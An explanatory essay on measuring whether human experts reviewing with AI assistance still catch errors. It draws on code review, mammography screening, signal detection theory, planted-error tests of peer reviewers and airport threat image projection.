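# Measuring whether AI-assisted expert review still catches errors

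## What AI-assisted review is, and what speed figures leave out

In expert review, a qualified person examines a piece of work before anyone relies on it. A radiologist reads a mammogram, an engineer reads a colleague's code, a court attorney checks a filing, and a scientist referees a paper. In AI-assisted review (assisted review, for short), the reviewer has seen, or can see, an AI system's flags, scores or draft verdict on the same material when deciding. The unassisted baseline is how well the same kind of reviewer does on the same kind of material without the AI. Organisations often bring in the AI because reviewers are scarce, and the results they publish are often about time.

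Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, has published one of the larger reports of this sort. Its engineers submit every code change as a pull request, which a colleague must review before the change joins the main codebase. Over about a year, the company rolled out RovoDev Code Reviewer, a tool that uses a language model to comment on each new pull request. The paper *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares 43,633 pull requests that carried the tool's comments with 42,981 that did not. The median time from opening to merging was 31% shorter with the comments, at 14.35 hours against 20.73. Human reviewers also wrote 36% fewer comments per pull request, 2.87 against 4.45. Atlassian's *How we cut PR cycle time with AI code reviews* reports a 45% time saving for the company's Dev AI team. Radiology has similar reports, including one titled *How much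 radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

Atlassian did not assign the comments at random. The tool posts only comments that pass two automatic filters, so the pull requests with comments probably differ in content from those without. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also tracked weekly figures from a year before the wide release to about six months after it, and both cycle time and human comments fell after the release. That makes a real speed-up more believable, although any other change at the company around the same date could have caused the same declines.

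The drop in human comments is harder to interpret. The tool may have pointed out a typo and a duplicate method name, which the author fixed, leaving the human reviewer less to remark on. Or the reviewer may have seen that the tool had already been through the code, skimmed it and clicked approve. In both cases the reviewer leaves fewer comments and the pull request closes sooner, so the comment count can't show which happened. Atlassian's *Developer productivity improved with Rovo Dev* presents the drop as reduced workload that frees engineers for more complex problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar fall, in human comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects, and interpreted it as a sign of reduced attention.

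In the Atlassian paper, only 4% of the tool's comments on a set of past code changes matched a human reviewer's comment in both place and meaning. If the tool seldom raises what people would have raised, it is harder to explain the drop of a third in human comments by saying that the tool raised the same problems first. This evidence is weak, because the matching test was strict and an author who reworks a passage after one comment may also remove other problems.

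The number of comments is a poor proxy for the number of flaws found. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that 43.3% of the comments from CodeRabbit, another AI reviewer, concerned functional defects, which human reviewers rarely comment on. So engineers could write a third fewer comments without missing any more bugs, if the comments they dropped were all about naming and layout. They could also drop only the few comments that mattered. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported both that AI clears away low-level issues and that review gets shallower.

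Even firm evidence that people looked less would not show what they missed. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around half. Reverts, which undo changes already merged, stayed flat as a share of the total. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A revert happens only after somebody has noticed a problem. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million pull requests and found faster decisions in many projects with AI agents but no better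 review quality. They measured quality by warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or an author who always gets the same reviewer, rather than by bugs caught.

### Catches, false alarms and escapes

None of these figures includes a count of flaws. A usable everyday definition of a flaw, from *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), is anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a fabricated citation.

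For example, a clerk might check 1,000 invoices, 100 of which show the wrong amount. The clerk reports 70 of the wrong ones and also queries 45 of the 900 correct ones. The catch rate (called sensitivity in medicine and recall in computing) is 70%. The false-alarm rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The other 30 wrong invoices are escaped flaws, which go out for payment. To calculate any of these figures, someone has to know which 100 invoices were wrong. Cycle time can be measured without knowing this because the software already logs it, which is probably a large part of why so many reports include it.

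In Lijo's thought experiment, two analysts get the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 84 minutes to the first's 56, but leaves both wrong figures in the brief. Lijo therefore proposes reporting time saved only alongside the change in escaped flaws.

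Reviewers can work faster without becoming less accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court files with an AI were both faster and more accurate than people without it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors in an AI agent's work faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Time figures alone would not show this difference in accuracy.

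### Where the AI sits in the review

Whether a person can still catch a given flaw depends on when the AI enters the review. Five arrangements are common. Many of the clearest examples come from breast screening, because several countries already have two radiologists read every mammogram.

The AI may sort cases before anyone opens them. A reviewer who receives a case with only a priority attached has to find every flaw in it unaided. If the sort sets a case aside and nobody opens it, no person can catch its errors. The result therefore depends heavily on what happens to unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with low AI detection, and 21 reached it when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect.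 Adding ordinary human review of unflagged cases raised those counts to 25 and 27. However, flagged cases got no ordinary review afterwards, so if a reviewer handled a correct flag badly, nobody looked again.

Flags can also appear during the reading. RovoDev, for example, puts its comments on the pull request next to the code. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes the same arrangement for mammograms, where both radiologists see the AI's marks during their routine reads. With this setup, the person alone must find the AI-missed flaws, the real flaws the AI did not flag, in material that seems to have had one check already. An obvious worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to overlook what it did not flag.

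In a third arrangement, the person judges first and the AI gives a second opinion. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, known as the GEMINI study, used this approach. Two radiologists read each mammogram, a third settled disagreements, and none of them could see the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman for further tests but the AI's output favoured recall, a panel of senior readers reviewed the mammogram with the AI's marked regions visible. Only the radiologists could catch cancers the AI missed, but they had searched without its hints. They might still have been a little less careful because they knew another check would follow. Scientific review has tried a similar arrangement. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ICLR machine-learning conference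 gave reviewers AI feedback on their reviews in 2025, after which 27% of those who received it made changes.

The AI may instead draft the verdict, leaving a person to approve it. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors that appear in a legal draft from omissions. A careful lawyer can catch a fabricated citation or a misquoted source by looking it up, but nothing in the text shows that a controlling precedent is missing. To find it, the lawyer has to redo the research the tool was meant to do. So only the person approving the draft can catch omissions, and this arrangement gives that person the least reason to look for them.

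Finally, the AI may replace one of two human reviewers. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes one design in which a second radiologist looks only when the AI and the first radiologist disagree. When the AI misses a cancer, the first radiologist has to catch it, whereas before either of two radiologists could. If each radiologist catches 80% of the cancers the AI misses, and their own misses are unrelated, two radiologists would miss 4 in 100 and one would miss 20 in 100. Real radiologists tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images, so the true difference is smaller, but one radiologist would still miss more than two.

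Sensitivity also seems to depend on which of the two readers the AI replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated three ways of using one commercial AI system on 249,402 past mammograms. It found no evidence of a change in sensitivity when the AI replaced the first reader. Sensitivity fell by 1.58% when the AI replaced the second reader and rose by 1.33% when it sorted cases into low and high risk. The radiologists' verdicts came from ordinary screening, so the simulation cannot show how they would have read the mammograms with AI assistance.

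### Three questions about the same tool

People who ask whether an AI reviewer "works" may be asking how well the AI reviews alone, how well a person and the AI review together, or how well the person still reviews where the AI fails. Good results on one do not guarantee good results on the others.

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from European breast-imaging specialists, reports on one mammography system in two of these ways. Scored alone, the system outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. When radiologists read with its help, their sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared rose from 77% to 79%, while reading time stayed about the same. The US FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* also separates these two kinds of evidence, with one section on standalone performance and another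 on clinical performance. The distinction matters because an AI that performs well alone may not perform well when paired with a person. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Neither mammography result shows how often radiologists found cancers that the system had missed. The three-point gain could mean that radiologists read better overall, or that they gained more from accepting many of the system's flags than they lost on everything it didn't flag.

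The clerk's invoices illustrate the difference, using invented numbers. Alone, the clerk caught 70 of the 100 wrong invoices. Now an AI flags 80 of them and misses 20. The clerk confirms 76 of the flagged invoices but has come to rely on the flags, and so finds only 4 of the 20 that the AI missed. Working alone, the clerk would have found 12 of those 20. The total still rises from 70 to 80, so any before-and-after test of the pair would show an improvement.

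Then a supplier changes its invoice format, and the AI flags only 40 of the next 100 wrong invoices. If the clerk's habits stay the same, the clerk catches 38 of the flagged invoices and 12 of the 60 unflagged ones, for a total of 50. An unassisted clerk would still catch about 70 if the new format is no harder for people. At these rates, the AI has to flag at least two thirds of the wrong invoices for the assisted clerk to catch as many as the unassisted one.

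When a reviewer and an AI together catch more flaws overall, it seems to matter little who catches which, provided the work is a steady stream of familiar cases and the AI's misses are no worse than its catches. It does matter when the material changes, when the missed flaws are the more serious ones, or when someone learns what the AI overlooks and exploits it. It also matters whenever the human reviewer is the reason for trusting the AI. Atlassian says that the final decision on RovoDev's suggestions rests solely with the human reviewer. New York's court rules, which Williams analyses, likewise treat careful human review as sufficient protection against AI errors in filings. The protection this offers depends largely on what share of the AI's mistakes the reviewer catches, and Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI do not measure this share. *READY or Not* warns that mandatory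 human oversight gives false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated component of AI use in those fields.

A low catch rate on flaws the AI missed does not by itself show that the AI has made anyone careless, because those flaws may be hard for people too. Comparing that rate with the rate for unassisted reviewers on the same flaws helps separate the two explanations. The clerk caught 4 out of 20, while unassisted reviewers caught 12 out of 20.

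## Measuring what reviewers catch, miss and wrongly flag

The invoice clerk's unassisted results fit in a two-by-two table, with one row for flawed items and one for sound items. The columns show how many of each the clerk reported and passed.

| | Reported | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 70 (caught) | 30 (escaped) | 100 |
| Sound | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |

The catch rate uses only the top row and the false-alarm rate only the bottom row, so they are safer to apply to a new batch of work than most other summaries. Suppose the next thousand invoices include only 10 wrong ones and the clerk works exactly as before. Both rates stay the same, but the share of the clerk's queries that are justified (precision, in computing) drops from 61% to about 12%, because nearly all the invoices are now sound. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The clerk judged 92.5% of the first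 batch correctly, but someone who approved all thousand invoices without reading them would have scored 90%.

A false-positive rate requires a count of the sound items that a reviewer could have wrongly flagged. Invoices and mammograms can be counted this way, but nobody can say how many sound places a contract or code change contains. A study of that kind of review may therefore have to report precision (the share of flags that are correct) or the number of false reports per document. Long documents also make it easy to overcount catches. If a reviewer rejects a flawed contract for an imaginary reason, the error is counted as "caught" even though the real flaw is still there. A fair count credits the catch only if the reviewer has identified the flaw.

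### Seeing better or flagging more

Suppose a year later the clerk catches 80% of wrong invoices instead of 70%. The clerk may have become better at telling wrong invoices from right ones, or may just be querying anything that looks slightly odd. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a radiologist who has to decide whether a hard-to-read CT scan shows a tumour.

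Signal detection theory assumes that every item arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed items arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, and a sound item sometimes looks worse than a flawed one. The reviewer sets a threshold and reports every item that arouses more suspicion than that. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws and raises more false alarms, but it doesn't make the reviewer better at telling flawed items from sound ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that audit recommendations, points out that a better ability to tell them apart and a lower threshold have opposite implications for design, and that a single accuracy score cannot show which of the two is present.

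The measure of sight is d-prime, written d′. It is the distance between the average suspicion that flawed items arouse and the average for sound items, in standard deviations. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas for d′ and for the threshold, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the catch rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into the position on a bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below its mean, so z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1. When c is zero, the threshold is midway between the two averages. A positive c means the reviewer requires more evidence than that midpoint before reporting anything.

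For the clerk, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.05) is −1.645, which gives a d′ of 2.17 and a c of 0.56. In the table below, d′ stays at 2.17 and only the threshold changes.

| Threshold (c) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sound invoices queried, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 50% | 1.5% | 14 |
| 0.56 | 70% | 5.0% | 45 |
| 0.24 | 80% | 9.2% | 83 |
| −0.20 | 90% | 18.7% | 169 |

If the clerk reached 80% by querying 83 sound invoices instead of 45, the clerk sees no better than before. If false alarms stayed at 45, d′ has risen to 2.49 and the improvement is real. So a catch rate published without a false-alarm rate can't show whether reviewers got better at their job. (Querying more may still be the right policy. If a wrong payment costs £500 and a needless query costs £5, ten more catches are well worth 38 more queries.)

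A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves a reviewer along the curve, while getting better at telling flawed items from sound ones raises the whole curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item looks more suspicious to the reviewer than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses, 1 for a perfect judge and about 0.94 for the clerk. Yes-or-no verdicts give only one point on the curve, and drawing the rest means assuming that levels of suspicion follow bell curves of equal width for flawed and sound items. To trace the curve without that assumption, testers ask reviewers to score how suspicious each item looks.

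An AI can shift the threshold without a detectable change in performance. Benk and Miller asked 290 members of the public to judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from GPT-4, which the researchers had calibrated to be right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But compared with people who worked alone, the threshold was 0.19 lower for people who saw only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation, so both groups needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. A group with a tool for exploring the evidence but no recommendation had a threshold close to that of people who worked alone.

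Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, though "bias" may be a little strong, since the unaided baseline was a very cautious 1.16 and the recommendations moved people towards the midpoint. The two also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but they inferred this from differences in task knowledge among lay people solving word puzzles, and radiologists could well behave differently. The result still shows why a test of assisted review should record both kinds of error, even if overall accuracy hasn't changed.

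### Splitting the assisted catch rate

A d′ for assisted review treats the person and the AI as one detector, so it gives no information about flaws that only the person can catch. For that, the catch rate has to be split according to what the AI did. Let a be the share of flaws that the AI flags, k the share of those correct flags that the reviewer keeps, and h the share of AI-missed flaws that the reviewer finds anyway. The AI either flags a flaw or misses it, so the assisted catch rate is

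C = a·k + (1 − a)·h

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives an equivalent equation, in terms of misses, for radiologists using software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms.

Suppose the AI flags 70% of flaws (a = 0.7), and the reviewer keeps 95% of those (k = 0.95) and finds 20% of the flaws the AI misses (h = 0.2). Out of 100 flaws, the reviewer then catches an average of 66.5 that the AI flagged and 6 that it missed, for an assisted catch rate of 72.5%. If unassisted reviewers catch 60%, a trial would correctly measure a gain of 12.5 percentage points.

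Suppose the organisation now moves on to unfamiliar material, as the clerk did when the supplier changed its invoice format, and the AI flags only 30% of flaws. With k and h unchanged, out of every 100 flaws the reviewer keeps 28.5 of the 30 flagged and finds 14 of the other 70, for a total catch rate of 42.5%. If the new material is no harder for people, the tool that raised the catch rate by 12.5 points in the trial now lowers it by 17.5. h was just as low during the trial, but the overall gain hid this.

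The gap between k and h determines how quickly the catch rate, C, falls as the AI flags a smaller share of errors, a. Here the gap is 0.75, so each ten-point drop in a lowers C by 7.5 points, and the advantage over unassisted review disappears once a falls to about 53%. If the AI flags no errors, C equals h, or 20%. If it flags every error, C equals k, and a better AI can't raise C further because the remaining misses are correct flags that the reviewer dismissed.

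The baseline for h is the share of the same AI-missed flaws that unassisted reviewers find. Suppose they find 40%. To reach 60% overall, they must find about 69% of the flaws that the AI flags. The AI has then raised the overall catch rate by 18.5 points through the flaws it flags and lowered it by 6 points through those it misses. But if unassisted reviewers also find just 20% of the AI-missed flaws, the AI has not lowered the catch rate on those flaws. The overall gain is 12.5 points in both cases. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, warn that common assessment methods may miss the ways in which computer aids make decisions worse. They developed another method and used it to re-analyse a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms.

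Strigini and colleagues think that measuring k and h once lets you predict C for a future AI only if the AI changes slightly. Readers may grow complacent as they get used to a tool, or they may learn where it fails, and a change in the tool's reliability can also alter how much they depend on it. However, fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer and the tool misses only some of those cancers, so readers may see too few misses to notice that the miss rate has changed. They would then keep their old habits while the AI got worse, which would help the prediction but be bad for patients. A code reviewer who sees the AI's mistakes every week has a better chance of adjusting.

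The share of cancers a reader catches also depends on the mix of easy and difficult cases. Strigini and colleagues give an invented but realistic example. On easy cancers, the reader catches 86% of those the tool flags and 82% of those it misses. On difficult cancers, the figures are 60% and 10%. In ordinary use, nine cancers in ten are easy, and the reader catches 81.1% overall. If the tool missed only a tenth as many easy cancers, this would rise to 81.3%, because the reader was already finding most of those the tool missed. If it instead missed only a tenth as many difficult cancers, the overall figure would rise to 82.9%, even though difficult cancers are much rarer.

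When these cases are pooled, the reader catches 84% of flagged cancers and 54% of unflagged ones. Most of that gap arises because the unflagged cancers are more often difficult, so it overstates how much the reader relies on the tool. So k and h are best compared among flaws of similar difficulty.

The false-alarm rate splits in the same way. If the AI wrongly flags 10% of sound items, and the reviewer accepts 30% of those flags and reports errors in 2% of the other sound items, the false-alarm rate is 3% plus 1.8%, or 4.8%. A reviewer who accepts every flag has a perfect k but a false-alarm rate of at least 10%, so k alone is not evidence of good judgement.

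*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the decision to accept or reject AI advice as a separate detection task. The person tries to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but also has a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting it, measured by c. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance, so its sign is not comparable with studies in which "yes" means reporting a flaw. In the model, a leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

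### Time saved, excess escapes and the break-even cost

None of these measures includes time, though saving time is often the reason for buying the tool. Lijo pairs a measure of time saved with a measure of excess escaped defects. Time saved is one minus the ratio of average time per task with the AI to average time without it, counted from receiving the task to handing over the result. Excess escaped defects is the share of finished items that contain a defect with the AI, minus the share without it. An independent auditor determines those shares by checking finished work from both groups without knowing which group produced it. A negative value means that defects were less common with the AI.

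Even measuring the time saved requires care. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, timed 16 experienced software developers on 246 tasks with and without AI tools. Lijo re-analysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% when averaging the proportional change per task, or 24% when comparing total hours. Lijo prefers total hours because a manager who talks about saving 30% of the hours means the total.

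A tool that is faster and lets through no more defects involves no trade-off. The difficult case is usually a tool that is faster but lets more defects through. Someone then has to decide how many saved minutes would justify one more missed defect, and the answer differs between a wrong figure in a board paper and a wrong colour on a slide. Lijo leaves that judgement to the reader and calculates the value at which the decision to use the tool would change. This value, the break-even defect cost, is the number of minutes saved per task divided by the number of extra defects let through per task.

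In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. Dividing the time saved by the extra defects gives a break-even figure of 600 minutes per defect, so the tool is worth using only if each defect takes less than ten hours to deal with later. Lijo borrowed the method from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings. A tool that is slower but lets through fewer defects is worth using only if each defect takes longer to deal with than the break-even figure.

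The measure depends directly on the catch rate. Suppose one item in ten contains a single flaw and the rest contain none. Unassisted reviewers who catch 60% of flaws let 4 flawed items through per hundred reviewed. On familiar material, assisted reviewers let through 2.75, so if they are also faster there is no trade-off. On unfamiliar material they let through 5.75, which is 1.75 more than unassisted reviewers. If they still save 18 minutes an item, the tool breaks even when the harm from each additional escaped flaw is equivalent to about 1,030 minutes, or 17 hours, of reviewer time. If only one item in a hundred is flawed, the same drop in catch rate raises the break-even point to about 171 hours. When flaws are rare, even a severe loss of vigilance does little harm per item reviewed, so the tool still looks worthwhile unless each escaped flaw is very harmful, as it is in cancer screening.

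A break-even cost also has some weaknesses as a headline number. It treats all defects alike, so one extra fabricated citation counts the same as one extra rounding error. When the excess is close to zero, a few more or fewer defects can change the result enormously. Auditors also miss defects, and Lijo notes that missing the same share in both groups shrinks the measured excess towards zero. This raises the break-even cost and makes the tool look better than it is.

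### The consultants and GDPval, re-read

A well-known experiment with management consultants has enough data for the calculation. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly gave some of 758 staff at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4, then the most capable model available. About half of the participants worked on product-development tasks that suited the model, and those with AI were about 25% faster and wrote better answers. The other half had to advise a chief executive which brand had the most growth potential. The researchers designed this case so that the spreadsheet looked complete but details in the interview notes changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to get it wrong when given only the instructions and the files.

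On the brand case, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% gave the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. Those who also received training materials on prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. Lijo divides the minutes saved by the extra wrong answers and gets a break-even point of about 49 minutes per extra wrong answer without the training and 47 with it. The AI was therefore worth using on this task only if catching and undoing a wrong recommendation later took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time, which seems unlikely for advice to a chief executive.

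The error would not have been easy to catch later, either. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had graders score how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without telling them the right answer. Recommendations written with AI scored higher even when they were wrong.

These consultants were producing work rather than reviewing someone else's, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. The researchers also chose a task on which the AI would fail, so the 48 minutes can't be generalized to consulting work as a whole. It is closer to a measurement of h, because it shows how people perform when the AI has failed. A firm that averaged the brand case with many product-development tasks would have seen a gain.

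The calculation can't be finished for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much time an expert would save by letting a model try a task, reviewing the draft and redoing the work if the draft isn't good enough. On the public set of 220 tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 to review a draft. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to write a draft, and graders preferred its draft to the human expert's 39% of the time. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 times. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speed-up is 1.39 times. The model alone is about 90 times faster than the expert, so review and rework use up nearly all of the advantage.

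Lijo objects to the assumption that an expert must redo every losing draft from scratch, since some might need only a small repair. If repairs took no time, the speed-up from a single try would be 404 divided by 113.5, or 3.56 times. He therefore gives a range of 1.12 to 3.56. Unless review became faster, even a perfect model could exceed the upper end only by cutting the few minutes it spends writing.

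Lijo's entry for quality is "not measured after review". Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the reviewing expert always recognises a draft that isn't good enough, and nobody audited what such experts would have let through. This could matter, because in their follow-up other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes.

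AI assistance saves about 44 minutes per task under the single-try estimate. If reviewers let through one extra bad deliverable in every hundred, each would have to cause a loss equal to 4,400 minutes of work to cancel the time saved, and most firms would probably accept that. If they let through one extra in ten, the break-even loss would be 440 minutes, little more than the expert needs to do the task once.

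## Testing reviewers with planted errors

To find the flaws that GDPval's experts let through, an auditor would have to search their finished work, and auditors miss flaws too. A tester can avoid this problem by deliberately adding flaws to the material, called planted errors (or seeded errors in computing), and counting how many the reviewers report. The idea goes back at least to radar surveillance, where artificial aircraft on the screen kept operators alert, and programmers had adopted it by the 1970s. More recently, Tufano and colleagues injected issues into code to test human reviewers, and OpenAI planted bugs to test CriticGPT, a model that criticises AI-written code.

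### Running the test

The tester starts with material that is as sound as possible. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 220 papers that leading AI conferences had picked for talks, because such papers contain relatively few obvious errors. They surely contain some, so a reviewer who reports a flaw the tester didn't plant may be right, and someone has to check the flaw before counting it as a false alarm.

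Next, the tester writes the flaws and records the type and severity of each. A sensible test of severity is whether the flaw would change the conclusion. A wrong percentage in a footnote should count less than a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. For *SciReview* (2026), a benchmark of conceptual errors in research texts, experts wrote errors that look plausible in context. The rules excluded errors that a reader could settle by looking up a fact or that made the text incoherent.

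Somebody then has to check that each planted error really is an error and isn't too easy to spot. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) had to start again because the first set of errors was so basic that AI models found nearly all of them. Tu and colleagues had language models insert about 15 errors per paper, and only a little over 10 passed quality control. A planted error can even fix an existing bug, as occasionally happened in *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, where researchers put single errors into versions of 17 Pascal programs.

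The testers then mix the flawed items with untouched ones so that they can measure the false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would look perfect. Both kinds of item should arrive through the usual queue with the usual deadline, so that reviewers can't tell which items belong to the test.

Two people who don't know which reviewers had the AI should score the reports, giving credit only when a report identifies the planted flaw. Schroter, Black and colleagues used two such scorers in a trial of reviewer training at the BMJ, a medical journal (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). The scorers' counts of major errors agreed at 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

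Finally, the tester removes the planted errors. A journal can throw away the test copy, but if a reviewer misses a planted error in code or an invoice, the code could go live or the invoice could be paid. The tester therefore has to keep a list of altered items and block each one until someone has restored the original.

### What journal reviewers find without AI

Medical journals have run the best-known tests of this kind on people. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, sent reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal a made-up drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average. About two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

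In the same year, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. The largest test came from the BMJ training trial. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that 607 reviewers received three test papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review.

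| Experiment | Reviews | Errors counted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | about 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 1 | 418 to 522 | 9 major | 2.58 (29%) |
| Paper 2 | 418 to 522 | 9 major | 2.71 (30%) |
| Paper 3 | 418 to 522 | 9 major | 3.0 (33%) |

A single reviewer without AI therefore reported between a quarter and a third of the flaws, but may have noticed others. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, reviewed a BMJ paper with eight planted errors without knowing it was a test. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalled naming three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering a fuller list, which the editors never requested. Many reviewers probably do the same, since there is little point in listing every fault in a paper that should be rejected.

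Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, though. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who didn't, even though only the first group had that reason to stop early. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned a biased method of randomisation, the error spotted most often, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Test designers can reduce early stopping by asking reviewers for a complete list of errors, or by planting only one or two in each document.

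The training trial also shows why both groups in a comparison need the same planted errors. Untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors in the second paper and 2.71 in the third. Practice, or weaker reviewers dropping out, may partly explain the rise, but the third paper's errors may also have been easier to find. On the second paper, the two trained groups found averages of 3.14 and 2.96, which is 0.8 to 1.0 more than the untrained group. Someone who tested reviewers on one paper before introducing an AI and on a different paper afterwards could easily mistake a difference in difficulty for an improvement of similar size.

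The two groups of trained reviewers also recommended rejecting the second paper more often (92% and 84%) than untrained reviewers did (76%). Every test paper deserved rejection, so we can't tell from these results whether training made reviewers better judges or just harsher ones. Including a few sound papers would have helped to answer that.

### Threat image projection

Airports have planted fake threats in live security screening for more than two decades. With threat image projection, an X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes its introduction in the United States. A screener who sees something dangerous presses a button, and the system reveals whether it added the item. If it didn't, staff treat the threat as real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image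 Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) gives two purposes besides measurement. The planted images let screeners see threats more often, which matters because people miss more of what they rarely see, and provide feedback that screeners would otherwise almost never receive.

From the start, it was unclear whether people react to projected threats as they would to real ones. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned a comparison of the two for the US aviation authority. Much better evidence has since come from a European airport, where Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners over four years. In 1,184 covert tests at the airport, people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and screeners found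 the item 79% of the time. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of finding the item for each standard deviation increase in their projection score.

However, screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of smuggled ones. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who spots 90% of projections to spot 90% of real threats. The scores therefore seem useful for comparing screeners, or the same screeners over time, but seem to overstate the real catch rate. Even the 79% comes from items that testers planted, since nobody knows how many real weapons got through.

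In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested whether screeners do well on projected threats because the images look fake. They used 83 screeners and 600 images from an airport. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb sat at an odd angle to a laptop and belt lined up with the tray. Screeners caught poorly aligned threats about 6.5 percentage points more often, but this raised the overall catch rate by just 1.1 points because it affected only a sixth of the images. Leaving out threats in simple bags lowered the catch rate by about ten points, so where the system put the threat mattered far more than whether the image looked natural. The same may well be true of errors in documents, where a forged sentence in perfect house style could still be easy to catch if it sits alone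 in a short paragraph.

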